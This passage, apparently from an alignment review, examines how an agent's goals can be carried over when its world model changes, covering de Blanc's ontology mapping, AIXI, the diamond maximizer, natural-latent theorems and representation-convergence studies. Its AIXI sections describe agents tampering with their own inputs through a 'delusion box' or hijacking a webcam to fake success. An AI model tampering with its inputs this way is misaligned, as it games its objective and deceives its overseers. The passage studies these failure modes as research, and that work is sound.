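Suppose the goal had instead been to stand at the second location, because someone wants a door held open there. The old scores (0, 1, 0, 0) become (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The third location has no door, but it is now worth about half as much as the second. Given a choice between the third location for certain and a 50% chance of the second, with a worthless location otherwise, the agent would take the third because 0.503 is more than 0.5, but the person who wants the door open would prefer the gamble.

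The number 0.503 reflects uncertainty about which old location the new one corresponds to. U∘φ turns this uncertainty into a moderate preference for the third location. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website about AI alignment theory, advises against optimising for a mixture of possible meanings in this way and would have the agent ask its programmers which meaning they intended.

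Successive translations with these maps can also distort a goal, even if a later system returns to the original model. Suppose a later system decides that the corridor had four locations after all and uses φ⁻¹ to translate the goal back. By de Blanc's figures, the second location then scores 0.851 and the third 0.142, where the original goal gave them 1 and 0. Systems could avoid this by keeping the original goal and model and translating from them every time, but only while they could still understand the original model.

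De Blanc observes that mapping from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the third of the five locations has only a 28% chance of mapping back to itself and is more likely to map to the second or the fourth.

He calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. Even a building with twenty lights, each on or off, has more than a million possible states, and a map between two models of that size has more than a trillion entries. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change.

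Readers raised other doubts in the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought the search for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution is treated as the truth. If a fair coin is the truth and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is the approximation, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Reversing the roles gives 0.53 bits. De Blanc at least uses the measure consistently, always treating a model's own table as the truth and the detour as the approximation. He doesn't explain why this kind of predictive error should determine what a goal means.

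### A difference the old model cannot express

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the four-location model was right about everything except the right end, which is really two states. In one, the agent stands clear of a vent, and in the other it blocks the vent and cuts off the air to the next room. Whenever the agent reaches the right end or pushes against the wall there, it is equally likely to end up in either state. The two states produce the same sensor readings, and moving left from either one leads to the third location.

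The best φ matches both states with the old right end. All the divergences are then zero, so by de Blanc's test the translation is perfect. The goal of standing at the right end becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which gives blocking the vent the same value as standing clear of it.

A successor with an air gauge and exact control over where it stands would predict what happens in the next room far better than the first agent could. It would still have no reason to avoid the vent, because the old model has only one state for the right end, and both of the new states that correspond to it get that state's score.

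So if a successor is better only at prediction, it won't necessarily be better at translating goals. It can find a φ with a better fit, but its finer model will also split more of the old states into cases that people would value differently. It needs evidence about what people wanted, and de Blanc's total has no term for that. A successor that predicts people well could work out what they would say about the vent, but it would have to look beyond the fit between the two models and be disposed to act on the answer. *Constituting What Counts*, which draws on phenomenology, similarly argues that the question for trust in AI is less whether a system can learn the right ontology than how to keep its picture of the world answerable to what people care about.

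Averaging also prevents any state in the new model from scoring lower than the worst state in the old one, because every translated score is an average of old scores. If the worst state in the old model was standing at the wrong end of a corridor, a newly discovered catastrophe could not score lower than that.

The method also has no way to indicate that a goal no longer refers to anything. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to something in the old model, however poor the match. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a system that has to locate the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that people have treated several problems of different difficulty as one. Some concern the level of detail, as in the corridor. Others concern context, and a better map between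 states of the room would not help with those. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another.

### Goals defined on what the agent perceives

Designers don't need φ if the goal refers only to the agent's percepts, or raw inputs, as in Hutter's AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, halving the weight for each extra bit of program. It updates the weights as observations arrive and plans for the highest expected reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average across all these environments under this weighting, though it does not get the most reward in every one.

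De Blanc objected that an agent might manipulate such a signal. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau for expecting this. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The agent can use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step, which is more than it would average otherwise. They argue that the agent will therefore use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. They make similar arguments about agents that seek a goal defined on observations and agents that try to predict their next observation.

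*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of goals. Its agent can value whole histories of actions and percepts instead of adding up a reward signal, which would let users specify what they want more freely. But some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and a utility function over complete histories doesn't assign a value to these partial ones. One reading is that the agent might die where the prediction stops, in which case someone has to decide how to value a history that ends in death. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to read the missing prediction as total ignorance of what comes next, and they work out how an agent could choose under that reading. However, the agent's goals still refer only to what it does and perceives.

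Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are doing, not about seeing pictures of happy dogs. An agent with this kind of goal would have reason to avoid the delusion box, because false observations would make the model it needs less accurate. Hibbard supports this with two simple examples and does not claim a general proof.

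The ontology problem then returns, because nobody knows in advance what the learned model will contain. Hibbard proposes that designers write specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, for the agent to match with structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, which is inconvenient but safer than de Blanc's φ, which always produces a match. A specification could still match the wrong thing, and the agent would have to match it again whenever its model changed.

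### The diamond maximizer

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, tried to isolate the problem by choosing a goal that involves no difficult values. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given a finite computer too large to physically exist. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If nobody can write such a program even with almost unlimited computing power, the difficulty can't be due only to the complexity of human values or to slow machines. Pärnpuu attributes the related page on ontology identification to Yudkowsky, who led MIRI's research on the subject.

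AIXI can't translate a goal about diamonds into a new world model, because its hypotheses can be any programs that predict its inputs, and Arbital points out that there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. For example, one program might predict the feed from AIXI's webcam by simulating a civilisation whose members work out what the camera will show next. If the designers ask for pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI could build a machine that takes over the webcam and feeds it those pictures.

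Designers might instead make the agent keep its original ontology. Arbital's version, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, so it can count the diamonds in each one. When it encounters evidence for nuclear and quantum physics, it can't adopt either theory, so its simplest explanation is that a huge computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Arbital doesn't predict what it would do in the real universe.

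Under a milder proposal, the agent can use any model for prediction but must evaluate outcomes in its original concepts. People seem to do something like this when they learn physics and still care about friends and houses. But the agent must still work out which arrangements of quantum fields count as a house. That requires a map from the new model to the old one, which is what de Blanc was looking for.

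Arbital calls the missing step "utility rebinding". When an agent that treated carbon atoms as basic objects learns nuclear physics, it should start counting nuclei with six protons. Arbital says that no candidate formula for this exists. De Blanc's criterion is arguably one, but only for models small enough to write out as tables. A formula would also have to handle carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons can't have meant to include or exclude it. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which knowledge of chimpanzee brains does not settle.

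One suggestion on the page is to restrict the agent to models written in a language that people can search, and to write a program that recognises carbon by its structure. The agent would rerun the program each time its model changed. Other suggestions are to identify diamonds as whatever causes labelled pictures of diamonds, or to have the agent ask the programmers about unclear cases. If it relied on the programmers, its concept of a programmer would also have to carry over to the new model.

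According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise well before an AI discovers new physics, because the AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns that they are made of something unexpected. A delegate could therefore face a translation problem during ordinary work. The page ends more hopefully, with the suggestion that programmers may be able to handle the problem as it arises, at least under partial delegation, if they can read updates to the system's representation fast enough or if most updates leave some levels of its model intact.

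A sceptical commenter on the page called the problem an artifact of the diamond example, because diamonds are so easy to define that they tempt people to specify a world model by hand. The commenter said everyone already regarded that approach as a dead end, and that an agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method to learn what it means under a new physics. This is a good reply when the agent can relearn the concept from the same evidence, but it doesn't help with carbon-14 or the vent, because the old evidence fits more than one answer.

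### Goals meant to hold in every ontology

Some researchers have tried to write goals that need no translation. Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, defines a state by what the agent would observe after every possible course of action, so two states count as one if no experiment by the agent could tell them apart. A goal written over such states applies automatically in any ontology. Kosoy proves that for every such goal, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of how well the agent is doing.

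She would therefore reject a goal that scored the two states at the right end differently, unless the agent could detect the difference. Otherwise, she argues, the agent could never learn which hypothesis about the reward was correct. She compares such a goal to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves exactly the same with or without it. The argument is persuasive in that case, but the people in the next room would notice the blocked vent at once, even if the agent never could. The approach also has trouble with an agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot might need to sacrifice itself for the person it protects, so its goal would have to refer to events it won't be around to observe.

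Kosoy's approach still requires converting goals that people have stated in a particular ontology. She doubts that de Blanc's map would produce a valid goal of the kind her approach uses, and suggests instead choosing the simplest goal that agrees with the original wherever the original applies. She leaves the details to future research.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, lets the physical ontology vary between hypotheses but keeps a fixed ontology of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations a given universe runs, and the agent's goal refers to those. The theory handles ontology identification by stipulating that the computational ontology is the correct one and translating the others into it. People would still have to specify which computations make up a comfortable room or a friendship. The original theory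 also required that running more computations could never make the world worse, so no computation could be bad on balance, however much suffering it involved. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a version without this requirement.

A less ambitious idea is to treat the old goal as limited evidence about what people want. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that students learn useful things from wrong models, such as an atom whose electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. If a strong AI system trains on unlimited examples from a weaker one, it will eventually copy the weaker one's mistakes. The essay proposes that each example should only shift the odds, say from 2:1 to 4:1, and that the examples' total influence should be limited. A successor could then learn from its predecessor's goal without treating it as conclusive. The author admits rushing the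 formal details and does not expect the method to help systems generalise to unfamiliar situations.

Decision theorists have a stricter rule for beliefs called "reverse Bayesianism", which *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) discusses. Under this rule, someone who discovers a new kind of object leaves the relative likelihoods of the familiar kinds unchanged. If red balls seemed three times as likely as blue ones, they still do after a green one turns up. A matching rule for goals would preserve every comparison between old outcomes, but it would not determine what the new outcome is worth.

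All these methods start from a goal and a world model that someone can write down, and trained systems provide neither. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover a model of the environment from the behaviour of an agent that is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals. That could supply something like de Blanc's tables of movements, but not U or φ. The goal is harder to recover because behaviour alone is weak evidence for it. The same paper notes that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure whether an AI system has them at all.

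## Theorems about concepts that different world models share

Translating a goal from an old world model to a new one would be much easier if both models had to share the concepts people used to state the goal. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that they would. According to the hypothesis, the world has compact summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, that capture nearly all the information about one part of the world that helps predict distant parts. Systems that predict well, including people, should therefore tend to find the same summaries.

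If the hypothesis is true, successors can check a goal without relying on their predecessors' translations. A system ten generations after the first delegate could examine the air in the room, find the quantity that "temperature" refers to, and compare the inherited goal with that. In the toy model of compounding error, each generation would then catch most of the error it inherits, and r would stay well below 1.

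Ordinary language offers some evidence that different minds share concepts. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a child who had to learn case by case which of them show a dog would need an impossible number of examples. Children need only a few. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that children have already ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. They also cite similarities between the internal representations of separately trained neural networks. But they acknowledge that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. They therefore look for conditions under which one model's concepts must be recoverable from another's.

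### Mediation and redundancy

The theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, who learn separate probabilistic models of the same environment. Both models cover X₁ and X₂, two observable parts of the world that may be far apart in space or time. Each agent uses a latent variable Λ, which it infers rather than observes directly, to explain what the two parts have in common. In the case of deferral, Alice can stand for the delegate and Bob for its successor.

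Suppose a sealed container holds gas that has settled to an even temperature, and X₁ and X₂ are the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of it. Before anyone has measured the gas, each chunk is informative about the other, because fast molecules in one suggest fast molecules in the other. Once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one chunk tell her practically nothing more about the other. This property is called mediation, and it means that the parts are independent given the latent:

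P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature also has a property called redundancy, which means that either part alone determines the latent. Each chunk contains so many molecules that Alice can get a precise temperature from either chunk alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent has both properties, but many variables have only one. A complete list of the positions and speeds of the particles in both chunks is a mediator, but nobody could recover it from a single chunk. Either chunk is enough to determine whether the gas is above 50 degrees, but knowing this leaves the chunks correlated because the exact temperature is still unknown. The exact temperature is a natural latent because it contains all the information the chunks share and no other information.

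Real systems satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The redundancy error, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after an agent sees one part. The mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), is the number of bits of information that one part still provides about the other once the latent is known.

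### Recovering one agent's concept from another's

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ mediates between the two parts, and either part alone is enough to recover another variable Λ′, then Λ is also enough to recover Λ′. This is because Λ contains all the information the two parts share, and they share Λ′ since each part contains it.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but a short calculation with entropies gives the same result. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known consists of what X₁ would reveal about Λ′ and what would remain uncertain even then:

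H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term can't be larger than H(Λ′ | X₁), the redundancy error for X₁, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. The other term also has a limit. X₂ nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can reveal little about Λ′ beyond what it reveals about X₂:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Adding these together shows that the uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus the redundancy errors for the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell state the limit as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. If all the errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′ exactly.

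Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent is a mediator. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it, whatever else his model contains. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they hold the same information under different labels. These guarantees do not depend on how many generations of successors separate Alice and Bob, as long as the conditions are met.

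Conversely, if Alice's concept is a mediator and she can recover it from any mediator Bob might use, it must be a natural latent. Bob could ignore temperature and memorise all of X₁. That counts as a mediator, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ gives him no more information about X₁. X₁ alone must therefore determine Alice's concept. Bob could instead memorise X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. This makes her concept redundant, and a redundant mediator is a natural latent.

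Developers don't need a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, so this is less discouraging for supporters of deferral than it may sound. A successor with the same architecture and training data as its builder is unlikely to memorise one chunk of gas and use that as its theory of heat. A concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate well into the successor that developers actually build, but they would need some other way to show that it does.

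An example in the paper shows how large the errors can be. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly always has the same one, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which heads and tails are close to equally likely to be the median.

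The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately, as in the calculation above, lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the error for the first batch is zero. By a rough calculation, the two medians would disagree in just under 2% of cases. So an agent whose ontology contained biases but no medians could still recover Carol's concept almost perfectly.

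### Where natural latents are missing

Many parts of the world have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts always agree on some quantity and are independent given that quantity. Three flips of a biased coin don't qualify, because the obvious candidate is the bias, which can't be learned from a single flip. Two batches of 500 flips come much closer, because each batch gives a good estimate of the bias. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on how the world is divided into parts.

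Everyday objects are harder, because no single atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog and not a cat. That information is spread across many atoms. Large pieces of the animal or samples of its DNA would be enough, but this approach does not work for everything. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, the position of one arm might be compatible with both mining and travelling, and there might be no small piece that reveals which the machine is doing. Researchers have considered requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the concept, but the simplest version of that condition fails, and they regard the problem as open.

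Natural latents can also change when the world does. In a gas that someone can heat or compress, you can estimate the temperature and pressure from any chunk. If the gas freezes into a rigid solid, you can instead estimate the position and orientation of the whole from any piece. Human categories can change too. Minivans and pickup trucks are easy to tell apart because manufacturers build few vehicles in between, but they could build more. A successor could therefore make a goal unclear by changing the world, even if its world model stayed the same. For example, if its technology produced many intermediate cases between people and software, "human" would no longer pick out such a distinct group.

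The mathematics has also needed repairs. The 2025 theorems require each part to determine the latent, at least nearly. A stochastic natural latent meets a weaker condition, which requires only that each part provides the same information about the latent, even if neither determines it. If every stochastic natural latent implied a deterministic one, the 2025 theorems would apply much more widely. Researchers announced a proof of this implication, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed in October 2025 that it relied on a false result about resampling, which replaces a latent with a fresh random draw based on the observed parts. At one point, the researchers who had announced the proof thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

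Lorell (2025) offered a repair in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, showing that resampling approximately preserves both conditions when errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence it is the same in both directions. About a year after the original claim, the researchers announced a new proof that stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones. The guarantee for Alice and Bob never depended on the faulty step. Still, specialists had believed a wrong proof for weeks, and a delegate could make the same kind of mistake. Proofs are easier for people to check than most conceptual research, though, particularly if the delegate writes them in a form a computer can verify.

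### A successor that predicts better

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob predict X₁ and X₂ alike, but people want a successor because it predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell's partial answer is that the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, any natural latent over those parts carries over to the new theory. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

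De Blanc's temperature-keeper shows the limits of this guarantee. Classical physics predicts the behavior of two chunks of warm air well enough that the concept of temperature that applies to them should reappear in quantum physics. But classical physics makes bad predictions about a diamond near absolute zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover the extremes, where people would most want it.

A successor can do somewhat better by testing the old concept against its own predictions. The two agents don't have to agree for the entropy calculation to work, as long as all its probabilities come from one model. The delegate could label many cases using its concept, and the successor could estimate how well those labels can be predicted from each part of the world. If each part is still enough to predict them well, the successor's mediator must determine the old concept, even though the two agents expect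 different things to happen.

Suppose the concept is whether a building is safe to enter, X₁ is an inspector's notes, and X₂ is a set of sensor records. The delegate believes either source nearly always gives the right answer. The successor understands structural failure better and calculates that each source leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty. If safe and unsafe are equally likely beforehand, that is about the uncertainty left by a source that is wrong 8% of the time. Even with no mediation error, the limit becomes 0 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 bits.

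A yes-or-no variable has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so an upper limit of 0.8 bits guarantees very little. It allows a translation that is wrong about 24% of the time, when blind guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The actual translation might be much better. A mistranslation would not always look correct to the successor that inherited it, and a successor that found such a large error would have a good reason to consult people before acting on the concept.

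A counterexample rules out any simple rule that a small difference in predictions can cause only a small difference in natural latents. Suppose two computer drives each hold a million random bits. The delegate believes that the drives are unrelated, so for the delegate their natural latent is empty. The successor believes that one drive is a copy of the other, apart from a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated. For the successor, the drive's whole content is a natural latent, with a redundancy error of about a billionth of a bit.

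If we take the delegate's model as the truth, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models is only about 50 bits, but the natural latents differ by a million bits. With longer drives, the latents could differ by even more while the divergence stayed at about 50 bits.

The example is less alarming than it looks from the numbers, because checking both drives once would settle the disagreement. Two systems that have closely studied the same part of the world are unlikely to disagree about it in this way. But a successor that expects hidden connections in places nobody has examined could have very different concepts there, even if its predictions seemed close to the delegate's by one standard measure.

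### From existence to a usable translation

Even when the guarantee applies, it establishes only that a translation exists. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁. It would determine the temperature, but nobody could work out the temperature without the key. A successor should be able to read its own memory, but people or an earlier system trying to check its goals might be unable to read it.

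Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that real systems will represent natural latents more explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited memory has reason to store it and discard other details. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from any one part, so a system that can't count on any particular input has reason to track it. These arguments suggest a tendency but don't prove that minds will converge. The memory argument weakens as successors gain memory, although even a very large computer would waste an enormous amount of computation tracking every molecule to predict a room's temperature.

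A related article, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, describes how to construct a latent from a known probability distribution over the parts. The method redraws each part at random, given all the others. For a gas, the redrawn chunks have new arrangements of molecules but the same temperature, because the temperature can be inferred from the other chunks. The redrawn copy therefore keeps what the parts share and loses most of the rest. This gives a procedure, not only a claim that a latent exists, but someone still has to supply the distribution and choose the parts.

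Someone also has to work out which latent people meant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have the "hard work" of matching words to natural latents over particular parts of the world. A room has a temperature, a pressure and a humidity, and each could be a natural latent over suitable chunks of air. The thermometer reading is also a candidate for what people meant, since it matches the temperature as long as the thermometers work.

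Shared concepts would still make the successor's task much smaller. De Blanc's map has to relate every state of one model to every state of the other. A successor that can list the natural latents in a room only has to choose between a few candidates, and a handful of well-chosen examples from people could be enough to settle the choice. For example, a case where the thermometer is broken would show whether the goal refers to the temperature or to the display.

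### Whether human values are natural latents

Temperature is an unusually easy concept, and the goals people care about may be harder to translate between world models. *The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, points out that people value trees, cars and the happiness of other people, which are all latent variables in their world models. Like Hibbard with his dogs, they care about how these things really are. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but an AI that wants to help and knows there are no ghosts has nothing in its own world model that corresponds to that goal.

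If the AI plans using the person's world model, it will make that model's mistakes, but if it uses its own, the variables that the person's values depend on may not exist in it. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. In the essay's example, an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country. Most of the pictures don't show the genocide, so the person ranks the worlds about equally. When some pictures include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks that world lower. The AI could conclude that people mind a genocide only when it is reported in the news.

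Some of the things people value are probably close to being natural latents. Wentworth's example is the tree, a pattern that recurs in many places, so an observer who examines one tree learns something about the next. Even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. Laws are a more surprising example because people invent them. Judges, police officers and citizens all act on roughly the same rules, so an observer could learn the rules from any large enough group of them, and would need to know the rules to predict what the others will do. An observer may be able to learn much of what people mean by "consent" from their speech and behaviour in the same way, so a successor could know the human concept very well without having any moral views of its own.

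Other values concern things that leave few traces. A person may hide distress so well that neither their face nor their conversation reveals it. The distress still matters, but it isn't redundant across the things that other people observe. The face and the conversation share information about how happy the person seems, so a successor that looked for a natural latent there would find apparent happiness and might pursue that. A more capable successor might be able to measure brain activity and hormone levels, and if both revealed distress, the distress would be redundant across its observations. But the successor would also have to know that people cared about the distress rather than the apparent happiness, which the theorems don't establish.

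Better measurement would not help in cases like ghosts. Suppose someone justifies nearly all their values by their ancestors' happiness, then stops believing those ancestors still exist. They might drop those values, keep them for other reasons, or reinterpret "making ancestors happy" as something more abstract, such as honouring what the ancestors cared about. They might also keep most of the values and revise only those the old belief had distorted. Even knowing every fact about the world would not determine which of these responses is right for them.

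A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argues that designers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching world models. People form and revise ontologies all the time, and an AI should learn the way of doing this that they endorse, which may differ from what they actually do. The commenter thinks the AI should also learn which beliefs people would endorse on reflection. Otherwise, even with a perfect copy of their values, it might make plans they had no reason to trust.

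This proposal suits deferral better than a theorem would, because a corrigible delegate can suggest a revision to a concept and ask people whether they accept it. The proposal also doesn't need a guarantee that every concept has a counterpart in the new ontology. But people can only judge a revision they understand, and if they disagree about how to revise a concept, there is no single answer for the delegate to learn.

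### The objection from physics

A further objection applies even to temperature. The standard examples of concepts that carry over from one theory to another come from physics, and the best is usually taken to be the reduction of thermodynamics, the theory of heat, to statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of particles. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that this reduction depends on choices the physicist makes. Boltzmann entropy is defined by counting the microscopic arrangements that fit a given large-scale description. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the physicist must divide the possibilities into cells before counting them. The laws of motion don't fix the size of the cells, and different choices give different entropies.

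The critics add that the reduction needs assumptions beyond the laws of motion. Those laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so to explain why entropy rises towards the future, physicists usually assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. One standard derivation also assumes that particles barely interact, which is roughly true of thin gases but not of liquids. No single microscopic property corresponds to temperature everywhere. In an ideal gas, temperature reflects the molecules' average energy of motion, but light can also have a temperature, and it isn't made of molecules.

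Changes of theory elsewhere in physics can be even less smooth. Textbooks derive Newton's gravity from general relativity by letting the speed of light grow without limit, but in that limit the single mathematical object that general relativity uses to measure space and time splits into two. To make the derivation rigorous, physicists first had to restate Newton's theory in geometric terms he never used. The outcome also depends on which quantities they want the old theory to get approximately right. If human physicists have to make such choices even in the best cases, a successor with other interests might choose differently and end up with other concepts.

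The best reply is that the theorem requires two parts of the world, shared predictions about them, and a latent with the right properties, but does not require one theory to reduce to another. Once someone has chosen the parts, whether a variable is a natural latent depends only on the probabilities, not on the observer's interests. The choice of parts also matters less than the choice of cells does for entropy. For example, almost any way of dividing a gas at equilibrium into large, well-separated chunks gives the same temperature.

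The theorem also allows temperature to have different microscopic bases, because the functions f₁ and f₂ can differ. If X₁ is a chunk of gas and X₂ is the light inside a hot oven that contains it, an agent can read the shared temperature from the speeds of the gas molecules and from the spectrum of the light. Similarly, the old classical formula would give different temperatures for a cold diamond and a gas in contact with it, but the two share a quantity, which is the temperature that physicists now use.

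This suggests how a successor could extend a concept beyond the cases where the guarantee holds. It could identify the natural latent in warm air, where the old and new theories agree, and then find the same quantity in the diamond by asking what bodies in contact have in common. The theorem doesn't prove that people would want the concept extended this way. For temperature, this method gives the right result because people use the concept largely to predict which way heat will flow.

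The critics have a stronger case about the choice of parts. Defenders answer that any agent's sensors are at particular places and times, so it will tend to divide the world by place and time as people do. But agents with different instruments could still observe very different things. Today's AI systems learn largely from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so the concepts they share may reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world. A system that learned only from simulations of quantum physics might form concepts with no counterpart in human life.

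It may not matter which explanation is correct for the first few successors. If they learn from human data, they will probably share many human concepts either way. The difference becomes important when later systems learn mostly from their own experiments, because the overlap could then shrink if similar concepts come from similar data. Developers could slow this by continuing to train each generation to predict the parts of the world that people talk about, since the theorem requires agreement only on those parts.

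## Experiments comparing the concepts of different AI systems

The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which two agents must share a concept. Researchers have also looked inside trained models to see whether they come to share concepts as they improve. If models do, a delegate has better reason to expect its successor to still have a concept matching the one in the goal.

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Two networks trained separately often produce lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one list has no particular connection with the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore check whether two inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

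### Scoring the match between two models

One common score is called mutual k-nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision model, A, looks at photographs of five things, and a language model, B, reads their captions. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that each model arranges the things along a line. A puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. B agrees about everything except the horse, which it puts at 5. For each item, list the two nearest neighbours in each model (so k = 2) and count the names that appear in both lists:

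| Item | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| Car | bus, horse | bus, horse | 2 |
| Bus | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The models share 8 neighbours out of a possible 10, so they score 0.8. For n items, where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in each model, the score is:

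S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Models with identical neighbours score 1. Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, because some neighbours match by chance. That is 0.5 in this small example and about 0.01 with 1,024 items and ten neighbours each.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that produces them.

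Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for each item matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, which means that about 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours were shared, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a major difference.

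They suggested several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about each event. Some learners train by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In such a world, these learners arrive at the same measure of similarity, up to a constant:

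K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If umbrellas appear in 2% of all scenes but 20% of rainy ones, the similarity of umbrellas and rain is log 10, whether the learner has pictures or text. But real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues note that an image can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech, and a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models, as their argument implies.

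### Correcting the scores

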